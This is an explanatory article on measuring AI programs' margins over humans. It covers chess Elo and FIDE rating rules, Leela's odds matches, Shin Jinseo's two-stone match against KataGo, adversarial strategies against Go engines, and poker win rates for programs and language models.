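The top two rows come from Sonas (2024), *Compression and Calculation Improvements*. The third comes from Sonas (2020), *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*, which covers 22,150 games. The third row's prediction would be about 96% if FIDE didn't cap it. The last row, which ChessBase published, covers only 199 games, so a few upsets make a large difference.

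Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out, though he had first suspected the curve that converts rating differences into expected scores. Players rated 1000 and 2000 performed as if they were barely 600 points apart, which led FIDE to compress its lower ratings in 2024. He mainly blamed the formula for first ratings. It rated many new players too low, so they took points from established players, who then took points from others.

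This deflation eventually reached the top players. The number of players rated 2200 or above stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 onwards, even as the list grew rapidly, and the number above 2600 had begun to fall by 2024. Deflation can widen the gap between a fixed engine rating and the current human leader's rating even if neither has changed in strength. Using Carlsen's 2014 peak avoids that problem, but ties the comparison to a scale that FIDE no longer maintains in quite the same way.

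FIDE's rules also affect what large rating gaps mean. Since October 2025, FIDE has capped rating gaps in standard chess at 400 points only for players rated below 2650. So when a 2700-rated grandmaster plays an amateur rated 1900, the grandmaster's expected score is 100% and the amateur's is 8%, which adds up to 108% instead of 100%.

The change has large effects near the cutoff. Sonas told ChessBase that a grandmaster would typically score 12.5 out of 13 against opponents rated below 2000. A player rated just below the cutoff would gain about five rating points from that result, while one just above it would lose about five. Hikaru Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 in a Canadian event soon after the change and lost 3.4 points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). Sonas thought a cap at 500 or 600 points would match real results better.

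For rapid and blitz chess, FIDE's *CM4 2024 12 Table of changes* (2024) keeps the 400-point cap but leaves games unrated if the gap is 600 points or more and either player is above 2600. Such rules may be a sensible way to discourage players from collecting easy points, but they remove or distort some of the best evidence from human games about very large rating gaps.

### AlphaGo's ratings

Go ratings have the same problems, with even larger numbers. In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published ratings for four generations of its Go program AlphaGo:

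| Version | Rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Won 60 online games in a row against professionals |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

A 4–1 result corresponds to 241 points, which would put Lee at about 3,500 and AlphaGo Zero nearly 1,700 points above him. At that gap, Lee would win about one game in 16,000. No match against humans could test that figure. Even AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record is statistically consistent with a true win rate of 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 480 points. Most of the published lead therefore comes from games between programs.

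DeepMind's researchers included the matches against Fan and Lee when they calculated AlphaGo's ratings, because self-play alone would have made the ratings unrealistically high. The matches help to set the overall level, but ten games can't establish that a 300-point gap between two versions of AlphaGo would still be 300 points if measured in games against humans.

Human Go lists don't all use the same unit either. DeepMind originally anchored its scale to Fan's rating of 2,908 on a list of professionals. The European Go Federation makes 100 points equal to one amateur rank. Under the formula it used for many years, a player rated 100 points above an opponent had an expected score of about 62% among beginners and 81% among the strongest players. On the Elo scale, those scores correspond to gaps of about 85 and 250 points.

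### Ratings from the quality of moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, avoids the need for common opponents by rating the moves themselves. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) describes his method. A strong engine first evaluates the possible moves in each position, and a statistical model then estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each one.

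The model gives the best move a probability *p*₁ and a worse move a power of that probability:

p_i = p₁^a, where a = exp(βδ_i)

Here δ is how much worse the move is than the best one, and β controls how strongly the player avoids worse moves. If the best move has a 50% probability, a move with *a* = 2 has a 25% probability, and one with *a* = 3 has 12.5%. The full model replaces βδ with an expression that has separate settings for a player's sensitivity to small differences, consistency in avoiding large mistakes, and tendency to be drawn to moves that look good at first.

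Regan fitted these settings to games from 2010–2019 between players with nearly equal ratings, at levels from 1025 to 2825. For a new set of games, he can then find the settings that best match the moves and convert them into an Intrinsic Performance Rating. These ratings let him compare players from different eras who never met.

The estimates are imprecise for a single event. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first in an 18-round tournament in Montreal in 1979. Karpov entered with a rating of 2705 and Tal with 2615, but Regan's method gives Karpov 2625 ± 155 and Tal 2730 ± 185. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Tal played better. The estimate for the whole tournament, 2575 ± 50, is more precise, and it is consistent with the players' average rating of 2621.

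The method is harder to apply to superhuman engines. Its training data stops at a rating of 2825, so any higher rating is an extrapolation. The engine that evaluates the moves also limits what the method can detect, according to the University at Buffalo notes. If a stronger engine finds a better move than the evaluating engine does, the method counts that move as a mistake. Kaufman similarly suggested that the engine evaluating the moves in nimh's conversion may have been too weak.

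Measures of move quality can also leave out skills that win games. A slightly inferior move may be a good choice if it gives the opponent a difficult position, and nimh noted that humans can do better against engines by keeping positions closed. Because Regan calibrates his model on Elo ratings, errors in those ratings carry over into the model. He began retraining it on games from 2025 onwards after FIDE's compression changed the ratings of players below 2000.

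## Handicap matches in chess and Go

Top humans and top engines seldom meet in serious games, because everyone knows the engine will win. A handicap gives the human a chance and makes the result more informative. From an equal start, a grandmaster could expect to score only one or two points in a hundred games against an engine rated 700 Elo higher, too few for a precise estimate of the rating gap. With a handicap that brings the expected score close to 50%, ten or twenty games can show roughly whether the handicap is too large or too small.

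Handicap matches measure a program's lead over human players, which engine rating lists don't. But the measured lead depends on how long each side has to think and on what kind of play the program learned.

### Leela's games without a piece

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. Its developers run bots on the website Lichess that start the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, these bots had played a million games by 6 December 2025. Strong players have also taken them on in longer contests. In this table, a time limit of 3+2 means that the human has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move:

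| Human side | Leela starts without | Time limit | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | a knight | 5+3, later 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | a knight | classical | 4.5–3.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | a knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, by mid-2025 | a knight | blitz | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | a rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
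| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | a rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, by March 2026 | a queen, while Xiong gave up a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara, a Czech grandmaster, prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and writing himself five rules, including keeping his king safe, exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet. Navara won six games, drew two and lost two.

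The bot then improved quickly. In December 2024, Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, wrote that nobody had managed even a level score against the current version at any time limit. Uri Blass, another engine tester, corrected him, pointing out that one anonymous grandmaster seemed to be level at 4.5–4.5 in games of 15 minutes a side. Kaufman was announcing a match between Leela and Liang, an American grandmaster with a FIDE rating of 2687, and expected it to be close. Each side would have ten minutes plus five seconds a move, Leela would give up each of its knights in turn, and the first player to win six games would win the match.

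Benjamin did win a match the following month, by 4.5 to 3.5, according to Kaufman in the discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third. The organisers then let Leela examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, which raised its thinking time from about 1 second to about 1.5. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four. Kaufman thought the change in results might have been a coincidence, and five games are too few to rule that out.

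In the same month, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, got one draw from nine games at the same handicap. He is much stronger than Benjamin, but he had three minutes per game instead of an hour or more.

Nakamura played Leela at three handicaps. He drew a match of one-minute games in which Leela started without a queen, and lost heavily when it started without only a knight. He also lost when it started without a rook, with two wins, five draws and seven losses, although he had the first move in eight of the fourteen games as well. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura was surprised by this loss because he had expected a rook to make much more difference than a knight.

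The Jerusalem event is the best test of slow chess. The human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move and earned prize money for wins and draws. They sat together in a club, which made cheating difficult. Leela played at blitz speed on one home computer, with up to twelve games running at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average FIDE rating of 2166. The strongest opponent was an international master (the title below grandmaster) rated 2463.

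Humans had to play almost perfectly to beat Leela. Lichess gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with an engine's choices, and nobody won with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores of 90–92%. Most of Leela's wins came from complicated positions in which the human eventually missed a tactic.

In the harsher 2026 challenge, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the human's knights. The first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours would win $300. The bot scored over 86% in its first 300 games, which were played at the original limit of three minutes a game or at faster limits with a little time added per move. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, an American grandmaster whose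 FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, won the prize. The next-best player, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32. In March 2026 the organisers opened a second challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight and games are three minutes with no extra time.

### What the missing pieces are worth

Chess books usually value a knight or bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. The Jerusalem report argues that these values apply to endgames, and gives different ones for pieces missing from the starting position. Its unit is the pawn in front of the king's bishop:

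| Missing piece | Estimated handicap |
|---|---|
| Knight | about 3 |
| Bishop | about 3.5 |
| Rook | about 4 |
| Queen | about 8 |

The report also estimates that a human needs a FIDE rating of about 2400 to score 50% in classical chess with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. Replacing the extra knight with a rook adds one pawn to the handicap and lowers the required rating by about 200 points.

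Nakamura's blitz results give a similar figure. His 2–14 score corresponds to a deficit of 338 Elo points and his 4.5–9.5 score to a deficit of 130, so receiving rook odds instead of knight odds was worth 208 points to him. The close agreement is partly luck, because estimates from matches this short can easily be off by more than a hundred points, and Leela had a faster computer in the second match.

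If every pawn were worth 200 points, a player would need a rating of about 3200 to score 50% against Leela with no handicap. That is 318 points above Carlsen's record, a much smaller lead than the 700 points or more that the engine lists imply. But this calculation extrapolates from a single 200-point step to three more pawns. An extra pawn is probably worth more to stronger players, who waste fewer advantages, so the true figure is more likely to be above 3200 than below it. The estimate is also for games in which Leela spends a second or two on each move against people who have 90 minutes.

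The estimates for two missing knights show how much the choice of opponents matters. In Jerusalem, Leela won one such game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743 (the average rating of the opponents plus the Elo difference implied by the score). Three of those games were against players aged 12 or 13, whose official ratings probably lagged behind their real strength, and a computer crash turned another game into a draw. The report suggests that an established adult would need a rating closer to 2000 to break even.

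### Why traps work better than the best moves

A conventional engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This works well when the two sides are close in strength, but poorly when the engine starts a knight down. Every move then loses against perfect play, so the engine has little basis for choosing a position that is difficult for its opponent over an easy one.

Suppose Leela has two possible moves. After the first, the human can win with simple, natural play, and Leela scores 5%. After the second, the human wins even faster by finding one difficult reply, but loses otherwise. The human finds that reply only 60% of the time, so Leela scores 40%. An engine that assumes perfect replies will choose the first move, while one that predicts how humans play will choose the second.

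Leela's odds bots are designed to play this second kind of move in two ways. The first is a setting called contempt, already used against Navara, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The second, added in later versions, is the use of networks trained on games with a missing piece. In the discussion of the Liang match, Caleb Bash explained that the specialised network does better because it maximises the expected score against an opponent of human strength. Blass gave the example that other engines will give up a rook to a simple capture to avoid a checkmate that the opponent might overlook.

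Leela also has to limit how far it searches to keep this style, presumably because a deeper search finds the refutation of each trap and rates the trap as a mistake, even if few humans would see the refutation in time.

Some of the odds bots' technique does not depend on human weaknesses. One participant in the discussion of Nakamura's matches thought the bot's "trickiest" moves would work badly against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, because avoiding even exchanges helps the side with less material against any opponent. A player with eight units of material against nine is still close, but after each side loses four, the ratio is worse, at four to five. He said the odds bots also did far better than normal engines against programs that imitate human play, though he expected a smaller advantage against traditional engines.

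The size of the handicap an engine can give depends on its training as well as its strength in ordinary chess. In March 2024, Navara beat Leela comfortably at knight odds. Less than a year later, the same handicap wasn't nearly enough for Caruana. An ordinary rating list would have shown little of this progress, because the new training was for games that begin a piece down. A conventional engine could give fewer pieces, even if it were at least as strong as Leela from an equal start, so using one to measure the superhuman margin would produce a smaller estimate.

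### What extra time is worth

Navara easily won both of his games at 5+3, then shortened the time limit to make the match more even. He scored five points from the other eight games. In one of his losses he had a winning position but too little time to defend it accurately, and in another he ran out of time.

Extra time helps the human more because the bots use only a second or two per move whatever the time limit. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela's performance rating was over a hundred points higher at the fastest time limits than at 3+1, although the players had also gained experience by the time they played the slower games. Humans took more than 70 moves on average to win, so one extra second per move gave them over a minute more in an average win.

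In one-minute games with no extra time, most strong players lose to the queen-odds bot even though it starts without its queen. Against opponents with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000, the bot won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 between November 2024 and late January 2025, a score of 81%. Kaufman said that even the best players needed an extra minute, or one extra second per move, to finish ahead.

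Leela Chess Zero compares two sets of rook-odds results to estimate the total effect of longer time controls. Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2, and 2321 in Jerusalem at 90+30. The difference is almost 600 points. People usually estimate the gap in quality between blitz and classical chess at about 500.

The opponents' strength may explain the extra hundred points. Leela readily accepts early draws by repetition when it is far behind, and weaker players take them more often, which lowers its performance rating against them. Its performance rating against the titled players in Jerusalem was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490 points. At 200 points a pawn, the two estimates make the extra time worth roughly two and a half to three pawns, or almost a knight. A claim that Leela is "a knight ahead" of grandmasters therefore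 needs to specify the time limit.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo played his three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He took Black with a two-stone handicap. Lantz explains in *go lives* that the handicap works as if Black plays a move, White passes and Black plays again. White normally receives about seven points for moving second, but KataGo received only half a point.

Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, consumer hardware from 2020, according to *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报.

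Shin lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo's opening surprised him, and his estimated chance of winning, which began at 99%, started to fall after move 70. By move 102 KataGo was ahead, and Shin resigned after 245 moves. He had hoped to win all three games, but now thought winning even one would be difficult.

In the second game, on 19 July, Shin tried to leave KataGo less room to catch up by steering play into a long joseki, a standard sequence of moves that players consider roughly fair to both sides. It lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board, and Shin still had his lead when it ended. KataGo attacked strongly in the middle of the game, and Shin said that at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and almost five hours.

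The deciding game on 21 July was much quieter. KataGo changed its opening, and Shin answered solidly and avoided fights. An attack he began at move 80 helped him build a large territory at the top and in the centre, and he won by 11.5 points. The Korean news site 이데일리, in *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), reported that he credited playing his own Go instead of imitating AI, and that he wanted to try a less favourable handicap next time.

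The result surprised people who follow the game. Yonhap, South Korea's national news agency, reported that most experts had expected KataGo to win the match and would have counted one win for Shin as a success. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had dominated earlier games in which it gave professionals two stones.

The match can't show whether two stones is too much or too little for Shin. He won two games out of three, and the exact 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning one game runs from about 9% to 99%. At the bottom of this range, a player would win at least two games out of three only 2.5% of the time:

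3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.094

At the top of the range, a player would fail to win all three only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*³ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.992

With two extra stones, Shin could be anywhere from 393 Elo points weaker than KataGo to 829 points stronger. Even this range assumes that his chance of winning was the same in each game, although he changed his strategy after the first.

A longer match could find the fair handicap more efficiently by adjusting KataGo's starting points after each game. KataGo would start the next game with a few more points if Shin won and a few fewer if he lost. The handicap would settle near the level at which each side wins half the time. Points also allow finer adjustments than whole stones.

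### One lead in points and in win probability

IT之家 puts Shin's initial lead at 18.5 points, and 羊城晚报 at about 17. A simple calculation shows where such a number comes from. Let *k* be the number of points that White needs to make up for moving second. If Black passed the first turn, White would be *k* points ahead instead of *k* points behind, so an extra move is worth about 2*k*. A two-stone handicap gives Black the first move, worth *k*, and one extra move, worth 2*k*. With *n* stones, the total is:

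lead ≈ (2*n* − 1) × *k*

With a lead of 18.5 points after KataGo's half-point, *k* is about 6.3. Each additional stone is then worth about 13 points, and a four-stone handicap would put Black about 44 points ahead. These figures assume that every extra stone is worth the same, which is only roughly true.

Going from two stones to four would therefore more than double the lead in points. But the estimated win probability is already 99% with two stones, so it could rise by less than one percentage point. The odds could still grow substantially, since an increase from 99% to 99.9% multiplies them by about ten, which adds about 400 Elo points.

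The second game shows that the two measures can even move in opposite directions:

| Stage of the second game | Shin's lead | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 18.5 points | 99% |
| Before Shin's cut at move 160 | 6 points | 99% |
| After the cut | 8 points | 98% |
| End | 4.5 points | – |

By move 160, Shin had lost two-thirds of his lead, but his estimated chance of winning had not visibly changed because less of the game remained in which to lose the rest. His cut then gained two points of territory but complicated the position, so his estimated chance fell. It later fell to a low of 89% before he recovered.

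These percentages are also misleading as predictions about Shin. A program trained mainly on games against itself learns how often a lead wins when the two sides are equally strong, but Shin, who had the lead, was the weaker player. He started all three games at about 99% and lost one. If his real chance had been 99% in each game, he would have won all three 97% of the time.

### Why a stone is worth more to strong players

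A handicap stone is worth about as many points to a beginner as to a professional, but it raises the professional's chance of winning much more. This is because beginners make larger mistakes, so the lead changes hands more often in their games.

Suppose that the final margin between two equally strong players varies along a normal curve, and that one player starts 13 points ahead. The chance that this player wins depends on how large the lead is compared with the standard deviation of the margin:

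| Standard deviation of the final margin | Chance of winning with a 13-point lead | Equivalent Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 43 points | 62% | 85 |
| 15 points | 81% | 250 |
| 8 points | 95% | about 500 |

The first two rows match the European Go Federation's old formula for a one-rank lead, first among beginners and then among the strongest players. Go players traditionally treat one amateur rank as worth about one stone. The third row shows what would happen if players became even more precise.

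This helps explain how KataGo could be hundreds of Elo points ahead of Shin and still struggle to give him two stones. The 2022 estimate of just over 600 Elo points corresponds to a 97% expected score. A 19-point advantage on the board would cancel that lead if margins between players of this strength have a standard deviation of about ten points. KataGo gained 14 points on Shin in the second game and seven in the third, so a spread of that size is plausible. But the Elo estimate was indirect and four years old, so its agreement with the handicap result could be chance.

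The changing value of a stone also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. If a Go program improves by one stone a year, its yearly Elo gains will grow as its play becomes more precise. If it gains 200 Elo points a year instead, each year's gain will be worth fewer stones than the last, so its progress will seem steady in Elo but slowing when measured in handicaps.

### The handicap against perfect play

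According to an old saying, a top professional would need three stones to have an even game against God. By the formula above, that is a handicap worth about 32 points. If the saying is right, and if two stones is the fair handicap between KataGo and Shin, then KataGo is only about one stone short of perfect play.

The saying predates modern Go programs and is only a guess, but a perfect player's lead over any human must be finite, because nobody can win by more than the board's 361 points. The lead may still be worth more than three stones.

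The Elo scale has no such limit in Go. Draws are impossible when White's compensation includes a half-point. A perfect player always wins from the side that the rules favour, and wins from the other side whenever the opponent makes a mistake that costs the game. An opponent who makes such a mistake every time scores zero, which corresponds to an infinite rating difference. In chess, the weaker player can still draw after a small mistake, which keeps the gap at the top much smaller. So as Go programs approach perfection, their lead over humans should level off in stones, but it could keep growing in Elo until it is too large to measure.

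As in chess, a player who gives a handicap also needs to set problems for the opponent, so the God in the saying would need to know which mistakes humans make.

KataGo might therefore be able to give Shin more than two stones if its developers trained it for handicap games, as Leela's did. Nobody knows whether such training would help as much in Go, where a human can fill much of the board with safe, familiar sequences. But the Seoul match measured only KataGo's lead at the time, and a program designed to lead humans into mistakes could have a larger one.

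### Opponents who exploit a program's blind spots

Amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs, including KataGo, without any handicap, which Shin didn't attempt. They used strategies that would fail against a competent human. In one, the player gets the program to form a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. The program doesn't defend the stones until it is too late to save them. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, is therefore wrong unless only matches between programs and professionals count.

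Researchers first found such strategies by training another program to beat KataGo. This attacker was a poor Go player in general, and according to *Champion Model Is No Go*, even a middling human could counter its moves. Elo ratings cannot represent the resulting cycle, in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and ordinary humans beat the attacker.

KataGo's developers and other researchers have since worked on defences, mainly by training programs on the positions that the attacks produce. This training made the known attacks much less effective, but researchers then found new ones that worked. More search also reduces the weakness but does not eliminate it.

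Unusual play has had more modest success against Leela. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2080, played 14 games at 3+2 in July 2025 in which Leela started without a rook. He blocked the position with his pawns and moved his king back and forth until Leela repeated moves. He won none and drew five, as many as Nakamura drew in his own 14-game match at the same handicap. Leela's tendency to allow repetitions certainly helped him.

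These results make it misleading to describe a program's lead with one number. KataGo is hundreds of Elo points stronger than the best humans when its opponents play normal Go, but it usually loses to an amateur who knows a working attack. More games against professionals would give a more precise estimate of its lead in normal play but almost no information about its vulnerability to attacks, because professionals have little reason to play such strange moves. To measure that vulnerability, testers have to search for attacks directly, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exist.

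## Poker and margins measured in money

Poker players measure a lead in money. AI researchers mostly study heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards and share five public cards that appear in stages. The players bet at each stage. A player who won't match a bet folds and gives up the pot, and if nobody folds, the better hand wins it.

Before each hand, one player must bet a fixed amount, the big blind, and the other must bet half as much. People play for pennies or for thousands of dollars, so researchers divide the winnings by the big blind and by the number of hands. Their usual unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, or mbb. Poker players more often use big blinds per 100 hands, and one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb.

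The unit is small because players win by small margins. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) gives 50 mbb per hand as a good target for a professional. A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 mbb per hand, because they alternate between losing the big blind (1,000 mbb) and the small blind (500 mbb).

### Separating skill from luck

Luck affects the result of a single hand far more than any of these edges. The results of DeepStack, a program that played 33 professionals, imply a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand, or 24,000 mbb. Measuring an edge to within 50 mbb would therefore take nearly 900,000 hands. In 2015, professionals beat a program called Claudico by 91 mbb over 80,000 hands, and Moravčík and colleagues use that match to argue that 80,000 hands may be too few.

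Researchers therefore try to subtract the luck. Their main method, AIVAT, compares the outcome of each random event with the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a player has a 20% chance of winning a pot of 100 big blinds, with one card to come and no more betting. The player's position is worth 20 big blinds. AIVAT subtracts 80 from the player's winnings if the right card comes and adds 20 if it doesn't, so the adjusted result is 20 either way.

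Earlier in a hand, nobody knows exactly what a position is worth, so AIVAT uses estimates. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, but they don't favour either side, because the corrections average to zero over all the cards that could come. If testers know a program's strategy, they can also correct for its random choices, such as when to bluff. *AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs a tenth as many hands.

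The estimates have to be fixed in advance, though. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, deliberately chose theirs after seeing the results of a six-player experiment. All 14 participants then appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb, which is impossible because they could only win money from one another.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

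DeepStack works out a new strategy every time it has to act. It looks a few actions ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth from there. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against professionals from 17 countries and won by 492 mbb, with a 95% margin of error of 220. After adjustment with AIVAT, the win was 486 mbb and the margin of error was 40.

The adjustment made more difference to individual results. Martin Sturc, who ranked first among the professionals, won 515 mbb over 3,000 hands. After AIVAT's adjustment for luck, he was 70 mbb behind DeepStack, with a margin of error of 119. Two other players who finished their 3,000 hands lost more than 1,000 mbb after adjustment, so they would have lost less by folding every hand. DeepStack's average margin is therefore a poor measure of its lead over the best humans. Brown and Sandholm (2017) also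 point out that its opponents didn't specialise in two-player poker.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which did face specialists. Libratus computed a strategy in advance for a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands and bets alike. During play, it solved the later part of each hand in more detail. Overnight, it worked out better replies to the bet sizes its opponents had been using to look for weaknesses.

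In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists, who shared a prize pool of $200,000. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, with a p-value of 0.0002. Carnegie Mellon University reported the lead as over $1.8 million in chips, but that total depends on the stakes and the number of hands as well as skill.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook, played six-player poker in 2019. In its main test, one copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Pluribus lost chips, as Kim and Sandholm note, but its AIVAT-adjusted win rate was 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. Facebook's AI research division described this as winning about $5 a hand, or $1,000 an hour, if each chip were worth a dollar.

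| Program | Opponents | Hands | Lead (mbb) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 | 40 |
| Libratus | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about 80 |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | about 49 |

The margin for Libratus is an estimate from its p-value. The evidence for Pluribus looks weak by itself, but a second experiment supports it. In that experiment, five copies of the program beat one human at a time by an average of 32 mbb, with a standard error of 15.

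Ranking the programs by these leads would be a mistake, because DeepStack faced the weakest opposition and Pluribus played a different game. A margin in money measures the difference between a program and particular opponents, so the same program can win by more against weaker players.

### How match length changes the Elo gap

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 50 mbb (0.05 big blinds) per hand. Suppose a player has this edge and the standard deviation is 10 big blinds per hand, which is low for raw results but realistic after some adjustment for luck. The player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the standard deviation of the lead grows only with the square root of that number.

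After 10,000 hands, the expected lead is 500 big blinds and its standard deviation is 10 × √10,000, or 1,000. The better player is therefore half a standard deviation ahead on average. On a normal curve, that gives a 69% chance of being in front. In general:

chance of being ahead = Φ(edge × √hands / standard deviation)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its average. Treating each match as a single win or loss and applying the Elo formula gives these gaps:

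| Hands in a match | Expected lead (big blinds) | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance of being ahead | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% | 140 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | about 3,160 | 94% | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 99.99997% | about 2,600 |

The difference in skill between the players is the same in every row. Ratings based on 100-hand matches would put them nearly level, while ratings based on million-hand matches would show a gap larger than the one between a chess beginner and the world champion.

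In real results, too, the Elo gap grows with the number of hands. Libratus's p-value implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. At that standard deviation, Libratus was about 29 Elo points better than the specialists over 100 hands, and about 1,500 points better over the 120,000 hands they played.

In chess, too, the size of a rating gap depends on the length of the contest, but this is easy to miss because chess players have agreed to rate single games. If one player is 100 points stronger than another and there are no draws, the stronger player wins 64% of games but about 92% of 25-game matches. Rating the matches instead would turn the 100-point gap into a gap of about 430 points.

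So an Elo gap in poker can't be compared with one in chess or Go until we choose how many hands count as one contest. One option is to match the games by playing time. Facebook's figures for Pluribus imply about 200 hands an hour, so a five-hour chess game lasts as long as 1,000 hands. Over 1,000 hands, the edge in the example is worth about 44 Elo points. Matching by the number of decisions would give a different answer, and neither choice is obviously right.

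A margin per hand avoids this problem, because an edge of 50 mbb is the same however long people play. But it doesn't show how much luck affects the results. If the standard deviation in the example were 24 big blinds instead of 10, the better player's chance of being ahead after 100,000 hands would fall from 94% to 74%.

### Poker tests of language models

Recent poker tests have mostly involved language models, and some are far too short. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) had each model play 100 hands against Slumbot, a strong poker program. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, finished 2,785 mbb ahead, almost 19 times Libratus's margin against the specialists. GPT-5, a far more capable model, finished only 120 mbb ahead. If luck played as large a part as in DeepStack's matches, the standard error for each model was about 2,400 mbb, so neither margin is good evidence of skill.

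In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands against one another. To reduce the effect of luck, they dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the players swapping seats. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 466 mbb. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the highest rating in their chess tournament, lost 152 mbb.

Grok 4 finished third in poker, winning 271 mbb, but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It made most of its money by beating weak players heavily, and won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. A ranking by matches won would have put it lower.

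Provost and colleagues tested models against a stronger opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which their company sells to people who want to study poker. It had beaten Slumbot by 194 mbb over 150,000 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands, and the researchers adjusted the results with AIVAT:

| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI (mbb) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 223 |
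| Grok 4 | 600 |
| Folding every hand | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

GPT models' losses fell by almost nine-tenths in under three years. Even so, GPT-5.3 misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reduced some of the remaining losses by adding a program that describes the situation to the model, supplies advice written by poker experts and rules out bad options. This cut GPT-5.5's loss from 132 mbb to 57, with margins of error of 25 and 21. The improvement of 75 mbb, with the same underlying model, is larger than a good professional's usual edge.

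These tests don't show how far language models are from human professionals, since Provost and colleagues report no human results against GTO Wizard AI. A loss of 160 mbb is close to what the specialists lost to Libratus, but Libratus and GTO Wizard AI may differ in strength.

The models also rank differently in the two sets of results. Grok 4 won more than Claude Opus 4.5 when the models played one another, but lost far more to GTO Wizard AI. The instructions were different, as were the stakes relative to the players' chips, which may explain some of this. Another likely reason is that Grok 4 raised very aggressively, which works well against weak opponents but badly against one that responds correctly.

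### Exploitability and perfect play

Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from perfect, without using human players as a reference. In a two-player game like heads-up poker, a perfect strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium strategy, can't lose on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats. A strategy's exploitability is the amount per hand that a perfectly prepared opponent could win from it, so a perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

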